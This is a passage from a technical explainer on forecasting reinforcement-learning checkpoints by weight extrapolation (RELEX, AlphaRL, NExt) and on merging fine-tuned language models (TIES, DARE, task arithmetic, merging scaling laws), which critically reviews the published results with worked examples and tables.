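| RLOO | 46.44 | 48.52 | 50.82 | 47% |

The paper reports a speed-up of up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the performance. But the real checkpoints at 40% of training already had 87% to 91% of the final accuracy. The last column, calculated from the published scores, better measures what the extrapolation added, which varies a lot between algorithms.

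AlphaRL also measures each checkpoint's accuracy relative to the fully trained model. A developer who stops early would have to guess that model's accuracy. MATH-500 was also one of the six reported tests, so the fit already used some of the scores it was meant to reach.

### RELEX, step by step

RELEX, the method proposed in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, needs no accuracy scores to make its forecast. It works as follows:

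1. Run RLVR for a short time, such as 75 steps, and save a checkpoint after every step.
2. For each weight matrix, subtract the starting weights from every checkpoint. Each difference shows how far the matrix has moved by that step.
3. Find the single direction that best accounts for all these differences together. This again takes a singular value decomposition.
4. Measure how far each checkpoint has moved along that direction, and fit a straight line to these distances by least squares.
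5. Read off the distance the line predicts for a later step, such as step 500, and move the starting weights that far along the direction.

For example, suppose a matrix has only two weights, which start at 0.50 and −0.20, and its main direction is (0.8, 0.6). If the distances after 25, 50 and 75 steps are 0.010, 0.022 and 0.028, the best-fit line has a slope of 0.00036 per step and an intercept of 0.002. At step 500, it predicts a distance of 0.182. The first weight moves by 0.8 × 0.182 to 0.646, and the second by 0.6 × 0.182 to −0.091.

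RELEX and AlphaRL use the term "rank-1" differently. AlphaRL makes a rank-1 approximation of the matrix of weight changes at one checkpoint, whereas RELEX flattens each matrix into a vector and approximates that vector's path through training. The change RELEX predicts for a matrix can therefore have any rank. Its prediction is still a weighted sum of saved checkpoints, with coefficients that add up to 1 but differ between matrices.

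The arithmetic takes little compute compared with training. Storage is a bigger problem, since 100 checkpoints of a model with 8 billion weights take up 1.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight.

### Results on three models

The researchers trained three Qwen models on the MATH training set, a collection of competition problems, with eight answers per problem. Each run lasted 500 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. RELEX saw the first 75 steps for the two smaller models and the first 100 for the largest, or 15% and 20% of the reinforcement learning. That is a share of this stage alone, and pre-training usually takes far more compute. The scores on the MATH test set were:

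| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 |
| Line through two checkpoints | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 |
| Full training | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 |

RELEX matched full training on the two smaller models and fell 1.1 points short on the largest. It beat ExPO, which makes a single longer step from the starting weights, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. Some of that lead may come from the choice of step length. The two-checkpoint line scored up to 2.7 points higher than ExPO, even though the two methods differ only in $\alpha$ if the first checkpoint is the starting model. On the largest model, the two-checkpoint line came within 0.2 points of RELEX.

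Most of the improvement over the starting model came very early. When RELEX used 75 observed steps to forecast step 100, the three models scored 67.8, 79.6 and 83.7. Forecasting to step 500 added 3.8, 6.0 and 3.3 points. These last few points are the extrapolation's real contribution, because a developer who stopped training early would already have most of the rest.

The levelling off also makes the test easier. Once accuracy has stopped rising, many different sets of weights score about the same, so a forecast can match the final score without being close to the final weights. All three models were also trained on one narrow subject, while developers often train on a mixture of mathematics, code and other tasks.

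The paper also reports five competition tests, on which RELEX averaged 1.9 points higher than full training for the 1.5-billion-weight model, 0.8 higher for the 4-billion one and 0.9 lower for the largest. Several of these tests are very small. The Harvard-MIT tournament test has 30 problems, each attempted eight times, and the smallest model got one of its 240 attempts right after full training (0.4%) and five right with RELEX (2.1%). OlympiadBench has several hundred problems, so it gives better evidence that the forecast models can solve problems outside the MATH test. RELEX scored 31.4, 47.4 and 49.6 there, compared with 31.5, 46.6 and 49.5 for full training.

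### The choice of window and the limits of the forecast

A developer has to decide how many steps to observe and how far to extrapolate. The researchers tried four windows on each model, with these MATH scores at steps 500 and 1,000:

| Steps observed | 1.5B, step 500 → 1,000 | 4B, step 500 → 1,000 | 8B, step 500 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.8 → 66.3 | 84.1 → 78.3 | 84.7 → 22.7 |
| 75 | 71.6 → 68.4 | 85.6 → 73.6 | 87.0 → 50.4 |
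| 100 | 70.4 → 71.2 | 85.0 → 61.3 | 87.7 → 82.4 |
| 125 | 70.9 → 71.6 | 83.7 → 50.9 | 87.5 → 85.6 |

For each model, the main results use the window with the highest score at step 500, which a developer without the test scores couldn't have identified. The average over all four windows is a fairer estimate of what to expect. On average, RELEX scores 70.9, 84.6 and 86.7, which is 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8 points below full training but still a good result for a fraction of the steps.

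When RELEX extrapolated from 50 observed steps, its forecasts held up at step 500, but all three models scored lower at step 1,000, and the largest fell to 22.7, far below its score before any reinforcement learning. These results, from the paper's table, contradict the abstract's claim that RELEX can predict checkpoints 10 to 20 times beyond the observed steps "with continued improvement", for which the abstract gives extrapolating from 50 steps to 1,000 as an example. From 100 observed steps, even a tenfold extrapolation left the 4-billion-weight model at 61.3, below its starting score of 64.0.

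Observing more steps improved the long forecasts for the largest model but worsened them for the 4-billion-parameter model. The paper proposes using how much the main direction shifts during training to choose the observation window, but doesn't test this.

The researchers also replaced the straight line with two more flexible curves, using the 1.5-billion-weight model and 75 observed steps:

| Fitted curve | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
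|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Cubic polynomial | 66.9 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Small neural network | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

A cubic can bend to fit small irregularities in the observed steps, and beyond those steps its cubic term soon dominates and makes the predicted weights badly wrong. The neural network did better than the line at steps 300 and 500. This contradicts the paper's summary that non-linear models bring no further gains, although differences of half a point could easily be chance. The line's main advantages are that it is simple and can't bend to fit those irregularities.

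### Is it really a straight path?

The paper's main evidence of a predictable path is that progress along the main direction fits a line with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. However, as with the averages in Extra-Merge, even aimless movement looks orderly along a direction chosen to fit it. We can calculate what RELEX would find if the weights took independent random steps of equal average size in a space with millions of dimensions:

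| Measurement for the 1.5-billion-weight model | Reported | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ of progress along the main direction | above 0.98 for most matrices | 0.96 |
| Main direction's share of movement among the top five | 81% (one matrix) | 84% |
| Cosine between forecast and real change at step 500 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Length of forecast change ÷ length of real change at step 500 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

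The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. By step 500, the forecast has gone more than twice as far as real training, in a largely different direction, as it would if training were a random walk.

A random walk would not raise the MATH score by 23 points, so the path must contain some useful drift. Most likely, a small drift produces the gains while noise accounts for most of the distance. Extrapolation multiplies both, and noise in millions of dimensions seems to do little damage until there is a great deal of it. This would explain why the scores hold up for so long and then collapse. It also means that RELEX predicts a later checkpoint's performance much more accurately than its weights.

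The per-weight medians of 0.73 to 0.87 in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* are stronger evidence of drift, since a random walk would give about 0.44. Longer runs should look straighter, because drift grows in proportion to the number of steps while random wandering grows only with the square root of that number.

Fitting past steps is easier than predicting later ones. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted lines to the first ten checkpoints of RLVR runs and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the weight updates, $R^2$ was negative, meaning that the line predicted the later values less accurately than their average would have.

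They also compared plain GRPO with two linear extrapolation methods, AlphaRL and one they call RL-Extra, on five mathematics tests, using 250 training steps in total for each method. With a 7-billion-weight model, GRPO averaged 23.1 and the linear methods 21.6 and 22.7. With 14 billion weights, GRPO averaged 26.3 and the linear methods 25.0 and 26.2. Linear extrapolation therefore did no better than spending the same steps on training. The paper credits AlphaRL to the wrong researchers, so it isn't certain which method each label refers to.

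### Alternating extrapolation with training

Because errors grow with distance, a developer can extrapolate a short way, train again to find the new direction, and repeat. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* calls this periodic re-grounding. Each cycle has $m$ real training steps followed by $n$ extrapolated ones, and every extrapolated step adds the average change of the real steps:

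$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta_{\text{now}} + \frac{1}{m}\left(\theta_{\text{end}} - \theta_{\text{start}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{start}}$ and $\theta_{\text{end}}$ are the weights before and after the real steps. If 20 real steps move a weight from 0.500 to 0.502, each extrapolated step adds 0.0001, and 100 such steps bring it to 0.512.

Raising the learning rate does not achieve the same thing as extrapolation. A single step's gradient has a correlation below 0.03 with the overall direction of training, so a higher learning rate mostly magnifies noise. Raising it tenfold lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition paper, from 42% to 32%. The average of 20 or 100 steps contains much less noise, so it is safer to magnify.

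The study's largest claimed speed-up is 6.1 times. With 20 real and 100 extrapolated steps per cycle, the model passed 38% on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, while standard training needed 1,100. Those nine cycles cover 1,080 steps, so each extrapolated step helped about as much as a real one. The speed-up was only 1.6 times for reaching 40%, where the best setup used cycles of 100 real and 100 extrapolated steps and took 900 real steps. The test has 30 problems, so the difference between 38% and 40% is less than one problem, and the measured speed-up depends heavily on which target score is chosen.

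With equal numbers of real steps, the method raised the mean score on four tests by 1.0 to 2.1 percentage points, and the gains came from mathematics. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored about one point higher at two training budgets and about one point lower at the other two.

Every cycle still includes new reinforcement learning, with new answers for the program to check and new gradients to compute. Extrapolation only reduces how often the developer has to do this training.

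Chen and colleagues also combine the two, in a method called NExt. They train for 150 steps, saving 15 checkpoints, and use these to train a small neural network to predict how the weights will change over the next 50 steps. They add 1.5 times the predicted change to the weights and then train for another 100 steps. This replaces a 400-step run with 250 steps, 37.5% fewer. For a 3-billion-weight model, the time on their server fell from 18.7 hours to 11.7.

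On four models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, NExt scored 0.2 to 0.6 points higher than the 400-step runs. The final round of training raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's mean score from 18.8 to 21.6 and the 3-billion-weight model's from 29.1 to 31.0. Chen and colleagues save 37.5% of the steps, much less than the 80 to 85% claimed for RELEX.

An extrapolated model can also act as a teacher. *RISE* (2026) moves a model slightly beyond its current RLVR checkpoint, then trains the original to imitate the result. In a direct test of extrapolation on a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model, moving up to 20% further from the starting weights never lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, and it added 2 to 4 points at steps 100 to 200. The safe distance shrank as training went on. The direction of extrapolation also had to come from reinforcement learning on checked answers. When it came from imitation alone,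 accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4% within 60 steps and the answers grew until they hit the length limit.

### Extrapolating outputs instead of weights

Extrapolation can also act on a model's outputs. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. Output extrapolation runs an earlier and a later checkpoint on the same text and extends the line between their logits:

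$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{early}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{late}} - \ell_{\text{early}}), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

If a token's logit was 2.0 at the early checkpoint and 2.4 at the later one, $\alpha = 1.5$ gives 2.6. This method leaves the weights unchanged, so it produces no new model that a developer could release or train further. Running two models for every token also roughly doubles the compute for each answer.

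In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, output extrapolation raised accuracy over standard reinforcement learning from 41.9% to 44.6% on AIME 2024 and from 88.0% to 89.0% on MATH-500. The researchers suggest that output extrapolation continues the early improvement while avoiding the damage very long training can do. But in the RELEX experiments, it was the weakest method on MATH for all three models, with scores of 64.9, 79.2 and 81.8. Those forecasts started from the first fifth of the run or less, so output extrapolation may work better as a small extension at the end of training than as a substitute for most of it.

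### Larger models, longer runs and tool use

The evidence that weights follow a regular path covers larger models than the evidence that forecasts are useful. The linearity measurements and the rank-1 results of Cai and colleagues extend to models with 32 billion weights, but the main AlphaRL and RELEX forecasts stop at 8 billion, and the comparison by Chen and colleagues stops at 14 billion. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* leaves models above 100 billion weights to future work.

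Long runs may be harder to forecast. The same study found that the weights stopped moving in a straight line around the time of entropy collapse, when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few answers and rarely produces others. According to the study, the path may also bend whenever the training problems change, such as when a developer moves from easy problems to hard ones, and a forecast made before the change couldn't account for it.

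Extrapolation would be most valuable for agents, which work through many steps with tools, because each attempt can take a long time to generate. *Correctness vs Efficiency* tested programming with tools and found the same trade-off between wrong answers and exceeded resource limits as in its other tests. But it extended the line between two separately trained models, so it doesn't show whether the first steps of an agent's training can predict the rest.

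## How to merge models fine-tuned for different tasks

Merging combines models from separate fine-tuning runs, whereas checkpoint averaging and extrapolation usually use models from a single training run. A merged model can therefore have a combination of skills that no single run produced. The models need to start from the same base model, which usually keeps them connected by a low-loss path. The best way to combine them depends on whether they were fine-tuned on the same task or different ones.

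### Several fine-tunings for one task

The simplest merge is a model soup, an average of several models fine-tuned from one base on the same task. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned each model with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so the models' task vectors share a common part but also differ from one another. Averaging $k$ models keeps the common part and shrinks independent errors of similar size to about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of that size.

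Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of two models and compared the result's accuracy with the mean accuracy of the pair. Averaging helped more when the angle between the two task vectors was closer to 90 degrees, and varying the training settings allowed wider angles. This pattern broke down at very high learning rates, where combining the models' outputs worked better than averaging their weights.

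A greedy soup normally adds the best models first, but the order makes little difference. In the experiment with 72 CLIP models, adding them in random order lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.03% to 80.79%, still above the best single model. Learning a separate set of coefficients for each layer gave 81.37%, but this requires gradient training with every model in memory at once.

A greedy soup is built so that it can't score below the best single model on the images used to choose its members. Wortsman and colleagues therefore chose the models using about 2% of the training images and measured accuracy on ImageNet's official validation set, so the reported gains don't come from testing on the images used for selection.

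### Task arithmetic

When models have learned different tasks, each model's skill is in the part of its task vector that the others don't share, and averaging shrinks that part. An equal average of eight models keeps an eighth of each task vector. Task arithmetic multiplies the sum of the $k$ task vectors by a factor $\lambda$, which the developer can set above $1/k$ to keep more of each one.

Setting $\lambda = 1/k$ gives the plain average, and $\lambda = 1$ adds every task vector in full, which can move the weights too far from the base. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors of different image tasks were nearly perpendicular. If $k$ perpendicular vectors all have length $d$, the merged model lies $\lambda\sqrt{k}\,d$ from the base. For eight models, that is $0.35d$ for the average and $2.8d$ for the full sum. The commonly recommended $\lambda = 0.4$ gives $1.1d$, about as far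 from the base as each specialist.

Ilharco and colleagues tested merging on eight image tasks, including satellite photographs and traffic signs. They expressed each merged model's accuracy on a task as a percentage of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. Merges of two models averaged 98.9%, and the best merge of all eight reached 91.2%.

These models combined skills but, on average, did not outperform the specialists at their own tasks. This is easy to miss when a paper reports only a mean score across tasks. For example, suppose a mathematics model scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in code, a code model scores 50 and 70, and their merge scores 76 and 66. The merge has a mean of 71, compared with 60 for each input, but it scores below the mathematics model in mathematics and below the code model in code.

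Adding a task vector from another model sometimes improves a fine-tuned model's performance on its own task. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a Google text model, on four language tasks and searched 427 public models for a helpful task vector. They chose the vector and its scale using held-out data. The mean score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6, with gains of 0.2 to 0.8 points on the individual tasks.

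Task vectors can also substitute for missing training data. Ilharco and colleagues used them to build a model that judges whether Yelp reviews are positive, without any labelled Yelp examples. They started with a task vector for judging Amazon reviews, added one from learning to predict Yelp text, and subtracted one from learning to predict Amazon text. This raised the smallest T5 model's accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, about halfway to the 91.1% achieved with labelled Yelp data.

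### When two tasks pull on the same weight

Suppose a base model has two weights, 0.50 and 0.20. Fine-tuning on mathematics changes them by +0.10 and +0.02, and fine-tuning on code changes them by −0.06 and +0.08. The two task vectors change the first weight in opposite directions, so averaging leaves it at 0.52, far from both the mathematics model's 0.60 and the code model's 0.44. The second weight mattered mainly for code, but averaging with the small change from mathematics reduces its increase from 0.08 to 0.05.

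Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, call both problems interference. Their method, TIES, has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, such as the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero. If the cut-off in the example is 0.05, the mathematics model's +0.02 becomes zero.
2. Choose a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes. For the first weight, 0.10 − 0.06 is positive. For the second, only +0.08 remains, so the sign is again positive.
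3. Average only the changes with the chosen sign. This gives +0.10 for the first weight and +0.08 for the second.

The developer then multiplies these changes by $\lambda$ and adds them to the base.

| Model | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics specialist | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Code specialist | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Plain average | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Task arithmetic, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.54 | 0.30 |
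| TIES, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.60 | 0.28 |

For the first weight, TIES keeps the mathematics model's change and discards the code model's change of −0.06, because the mathematics model's change was larger. Yadav and colleagues support the trimming step with a test on eleven specialists, in which keeping only the largest 20% of the changes gave about the same performance as keeping all of them. But a larger change isn't always more important, so discarding −0.06 might damage the code model's skill.

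An older method, Fisher merging, estimates importance directly. *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as averaging the models' values, weighted by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive each model's predictions are to its value. If the Fisher information is 9 for the mathematics model's 0.60 and 1 for the code model's 0.44, the merged value is $(9 \times 0.60 + 1 \times 0.44)/10 = 0.584$. The method needs example data and gradients.

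Yadav and colleagues compared these methods on two text networks and two image networks. They tuned the settings on validation data for all the methods below except the plain average, which has none:

| Network | Separate specialists | Trained on all tasks | Plain average | Fisher merging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 82.8 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 73.9 |
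| T5-large | 88.8 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 73.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 93.5 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

TIES beat task arithmetic by 0.7 to 3.6 points but scored 8 to 17 points below the individual fine-tuned models. A single network trained on all the tasks together came much closer to their scores. Merging is therefore most useful when the developer no longer has the training data or wants to avoid another training run.

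The advantage of TIES also depends on its settings. With fixed settings instead of tuned ones, it scored 69.7 on T5-base, compared with 73.2 for task arithmetic. On ViT-B/32, it scored 72.4, compared with 60.4 for task arithmetic.

### Dropping changes at random

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, proposed DARE ("drop and rescale"), which sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability $p$ and divides the surviving changes by $1-p$. The rescaling keeps the expected value of every change the same. With $p = 0.9$, about one change in ten survives, at ten times its original size.

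In the two-weight example, let $p = 0.5$, so that surviving changes double, and then combine the two task vectors with $\lambda = 0.5$. The first weight has four equally likely outcomes:

| Changes that survive | Calculation | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 + 0 | 0.50 |
| Mathematics only | 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Code only | 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Both | 0.50 + 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.12) | 0.54 |

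The mean of the four is 0.52, the same as the plain average, so DARE adds noise without changing the expected weights. Some of the contested weights take the mathematics model's value and others the code model's. With $p = 0.9$, both models' changes survive at only 1% of the weights, so they rarely conflict directly. Any benefit must come from this separation or from combining DARE with a method such as TIES.

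Models can lose so many of their fine-tuning changes because each output sums the effects of many changes, and much of the noise from dropping some of them cancels out. Suppose 10,000 changes each add 0.001 to an output, for a total of 10. After DARE with $p = 0.9$, the expected total is still 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3, or 3% of the total. With only 100 changes, the standard deviation would be 30% of the total. This fits the finding that larger models can lose a larger share of their changes. Yu and colleagues removed up to 99% of the changes from a model with 70 billion weights, with little effect on performance.

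DARE drops some of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights and rescales the rest. Without rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably hurt performance. DARE also depends on the changes being small. The fine-tuned models that Yu and colleagues tested usually differed from their bases by less than 0.002 per weight. After continued pre-training, the differences could reach about 0.03, and DARE no longer worked.

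DARE's headline results call for caution. Yu and colleagues report that merging a code model with an instruction-following model improved on the code model by 19.57% on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. They don't compare the merge with the instruction-following model, which may have been better at programming than the code model. They also note that averaging the weights of such models already gives satisfactory results.

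### Letting a search choose the recipe

Each merge requires choosing models, a method, the scale of each task vector and how many changes to drop. Akiba, Shing and colleagues automated these choices in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). Their search combines TIES with DARE and gives every layer its own settings for dropping changes and mixing models. The algorithm, CMA-ES, generates a group of candidate settings, tests the resulting models and generates the next group around the best performers. Developers can rank the models by any numerical score they want to raise, such as accuracy on mathematics problems.

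They also searched for ways to stack whole layers from different models. Text might pass through the first ten layers of one model and then continue at the twelfth layer of another. This keeps the weights inside each layer unchanged, so the models don't need compatible weights, but it creates a new architecture.

When layers from two 32-layer models are stacked, there are 65 choices at each step, counting "no layer", so a path of 60 steps has $65^{60}$ possibilities, or about $10^{109}$. Akiba and colleagues narrowed the search by listing all the layers in their original order, repeating the list a few times and deciding only whether to include each entry. With three copies of the list, there are $2^{192}$ possibilities, or about $10^{58}$, still far too many to test one by one.

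The main demonstration was a 7-billion-weight model that combined Japanese with mathematical reasoning. Akiba and colleagues report that it outperformed some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion weights. Because those models were older and came from other developers, the comparison doesn't isolate how much the search added. A search that tests many candidates can also overfit the questions used to score them.

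*Model Merging* points out that evolutionary search takes a lot of compute because it tests so many models. For example, testing 1,000 candidates with 7 billion weights on 300,000 tokens each takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. That is far more than a plain average takes, but training one such model on a trillion tokens takes about 10,000 times as much. Song and Zheng report that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to predict which settings to test next, needs far fewer tests when the search covers only mixing coefficients.

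### How much each additional model contributes

In *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how the loss changes with the number of models merged. They fine-tuned nine specialists from each of several Qwen2.5 base models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Five specialised in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in code. They then merged different subsets of the specialists by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES or DARE, producing 10,866 models in total.

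For a base with $N$ weights and a merge of $k$ specialists, the average loss closely followed this formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \underbrace{L_* + BN^{-\beta}}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{\frac{A_0N^{-\gamma}}{k+b}}_{\text{tail}}$$

The floor depends only on the size of the base model, and adding specialists shrinks the tail roughly as $1/k$. The other symbols are constants fitted to the measurements, and $b$ is usually small.

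An example with illustrative constants, not taken from the paper, shows why most of the gain comes early. It uses a floor of 0.45 and a tail of $0.15/(k+b)$, with $b = 0.5$.

| Specialists merged | Loss | Share of the improvement from one to nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.510 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.493 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.477 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.473 | 91% |
| 9 | 0.466 | 100% |

In this example, going from nine specialists to eighteen would lower the loss by only another 0.008. Wang and colleagues measured a similar pattern. Five specialists typically gave at least 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave at least 90%.

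The explanation is almost the same as for checkpoint averaging, with differences between task vectors in place of the bouncing. For equally weighted merges, Wang and colleagues derive a tail of

$$\frac{c^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)}{2k}.$$

Here $c$ is the total scale of the task vectors, $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and $\Sigma$ describes how widely the task vectors spread. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, adds up the products of curvature and spread. The tail is therefore large when the task vectors spread widely in directions where the loss curves sharply.

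This derivation doesn't assume that the specialists are good. If every task vector were random noise with a mean of zero, merging more of them would produce the same kind of curve, levelling off at the base model's loss. A developer can learn from a close fit how quickly adding models lowers the loss, but would still need to compare the merge with the base model to see whether it is better.

The curve also doesn't show how the merge compares with the specialist trained for each task. On algebra problems, the average for $k = 1$ covers all nine specialists, eight of which were trained on something else. A merge can easily beat that average and still be worse at algebra than the algebra specialist.

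The curve is regular enough that Wang and colleagues could predict all of it from merges of one, two and four specialists, which is useful for planning. The merging method mattered less as more models were merged. For models with 32 billion weights, task arithmetic and TIES were slightly better with few specialists, but by about eight specialists all four methods were within roughly 2% of each other.

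Benchmark scores followed the formula less closely. On two Llama models, they rose until about three specialists were merged, then levelled off, and they varied much more between subsets. Wang and colleagues also say that merging can approach the performance of training on all the tasks together while using negligible GPU-hours. That estimate must leave out the time spent fine-tuning the nine specialists.

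### Merging arbitrary public models

Wang and colleagues trained their nine Qwen specialists with one recipe and also used public models to test the formula more widely. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, studied only public models and measured benchmark accuracy instead of loss. They chose four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights and twelve fine-tuned versions of each, including one for evaluating business offers from the television show *Shark Tank*. They merged 15 random subsets at each size of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models, as well as all twelve together, and tested every merge on 16 general benchmarks.

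The merges of all twelve changed the mean accuracy of the base models by these numbers of percentage points:

| Base model | Base accuracy | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock | TSV-Merge | Iso-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.3 | +0.89 | +0.27 | +0.09 | −0.33 | −2.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | +1.56 | +0.08 | +0.36 | −3.79 | −8.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3 | +0.88 | +0.24 | +0.01 | −2.04 | −6.95 |
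| Qwen3 8B | 58.8 | +0.74 | −0.08 | +0.05 | −3.28 | −3.16 |

Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base to the average, and moves less when the task vectors point in different directions. TSV-Merge and Iso-C break the changes to each weight matrix into separate directions. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions of each task vector and makes them perpendicular to each other, while Iso-C gives all the directions of the combined change equal strength. Both moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did, which probably explains their losses. A sixth method, Subspace Boosting, strengthens the weaker directions. Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting gained 1.07 points on average when merging all twelve models, about the same as task arithmetic alone, but lost 4.52 points on average when merging two.

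Task arithmetic improved on the base model in every tested merge of six or more models, but in only about half of the two-model merges. The larger merges are not independent tests because they share many of their input models, but the pattern was the same for all four base models.

The averages over the four bases also follow the $1/k$ shape that Wang and colleagues found for loss. We can choose two constants so that the curve matches the first and last rows, then compare the rows between them:

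| Models merged | Change from base in points | $1.21 - 2.32/k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 6 | +0.74 | +0.82 |
| 8 | +0.87 | +0.92 |
| 10 | +0.93 | +0.98 |
| 12 | +1.02 | +1.02 |

Of the 2.13-point rise, 1.11 points only reverse the average drop from fine-tuning in these general scores. The remaining 1.02 points are a gain over the base model. The averaged task vectors apparently share a small useful direction, which becomes visible once their individual side effects cancel.

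### Why the simplest method won

Hitit and colleagues used mergekit, a popular merging program, with a default setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by their number, so their "task arithmetic" was a plain average. The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, so an average of twelve vectors of equal length would be about 29% as long as each one, and the merged model would stay close to the base. When the researchers turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as they raised $\lambda$.

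The comparison with TIES is less clear than it looks in the table. The researchers used $\lambda = 0.1$ for TIES because larger values lowered accuracy, but this also kept its merges very close to the base. They suspect that TIES did worse because trimming removes small changes and choosing signs removes opposing ones, so the remaining changes can't cancel each other. Cancelling helps when most individual changes are side effects, but hurts when they are skills the developer wants to keep. The results therefore support gentle averaging for arbitrary models, but don't show that TIES is worse for specialists.

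Hitit and colleagues also claim that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuning for three of the four base models. They report that, with twelve models, it led by 0.82 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.72 for Qwen3 4B and 1.49 for Qwen3 8B, but trailed by 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B.

But their tables contradict this comparison. They list the best fine-tuned version of Qwen3 4B at 54.5, yet also show that 75% of the twelve individual versions scored higher. A quarter even beat the base model's 55.3. The results for the other three base models have similar contradictions. The gains over the base models don't depend on this mistake, but it remains uncertain whether merging beat the best single fine-tuned version.

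### Why matched specialists can behave differently

Matched specialists share a training recipe, so their task vectors tend to have similar lengths, and each has a distinct purpose. Public models may lack all of these properties. A model trained at a high learning rate may have a much longer task vector, which dominates the sum and determines the outcome of most sign conflicts in TIES. Some models even have opposing purposes. The Llama 3.2 3B set included one model fine-tuned for safety and another "abliterated" to remove its tendency to refuse requests.

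The tests differ too. Yadav and colleagues tested their merges on the tasks that the specialists had learned, which measures how well merging combines skills. Hitit and colleagues used the same 16 benchmarks for every model, which mostly measures whether merging improves general ability. A merge could keep a specialised skill without that skill raising its score on those benchmarks.

In a smaller experiment, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models and three medical models based on Qwen3. A merge of all six scored almost the same on the medical tests as a merge of the three medical models, and the same was true for mathematics. They take this as evidence that specialists with clear roles interfere little with each other. That is plausible, but the merges may also have scored alike because they stayed close to the base model and lost most of what the specialists learned. Comparing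 the merges with the base model and with each specialist would settle the question.

### Specialist merging in released models

Some developers merge specialist models to avoid maintaining a separate model for each skill. The Canadian company Cohere used merging to combine several skills in Command A, its language model for businesses. Hitit and colleagues summarise the 2025 report on Command A and a merging benchmark as showing that merged models keep much of the specialists' performance in their own fields but do not surpass it.

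A merged model can also be an intermediate step in training another model. According to Hitit and colleagues, the developers of the Granite Embedding R2 models merged models trained for different objectives into a teacher, then trained another model to imitate it (distillation). The final weights in such a case come from gradient training, so it may not be possible to tell from the released file that merging was used.

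Some merges combine checkpoints of one model rather than separate specialists. In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) used TIES to merge five checkpoints from different stages of training CulturalPangea, a model that answers questions about images in many languages. The merge raised mean accuracy by about 0.8 points over the best checkpoint, but this gain is closer in kind to those from checkpoint averaging. The researchers chose TIES over two similar methods because it had the highest average accuracy, which may have made the gain look slightly larger than it was.

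## How to blend a reasoning model with a faster model

Some developers release a language model in two versions. The reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, while the direct model answers almost at once. The reasoning model is usually more accurate on hard problems, but it writes many more tokens. A weighted mean of the two gives models in between:

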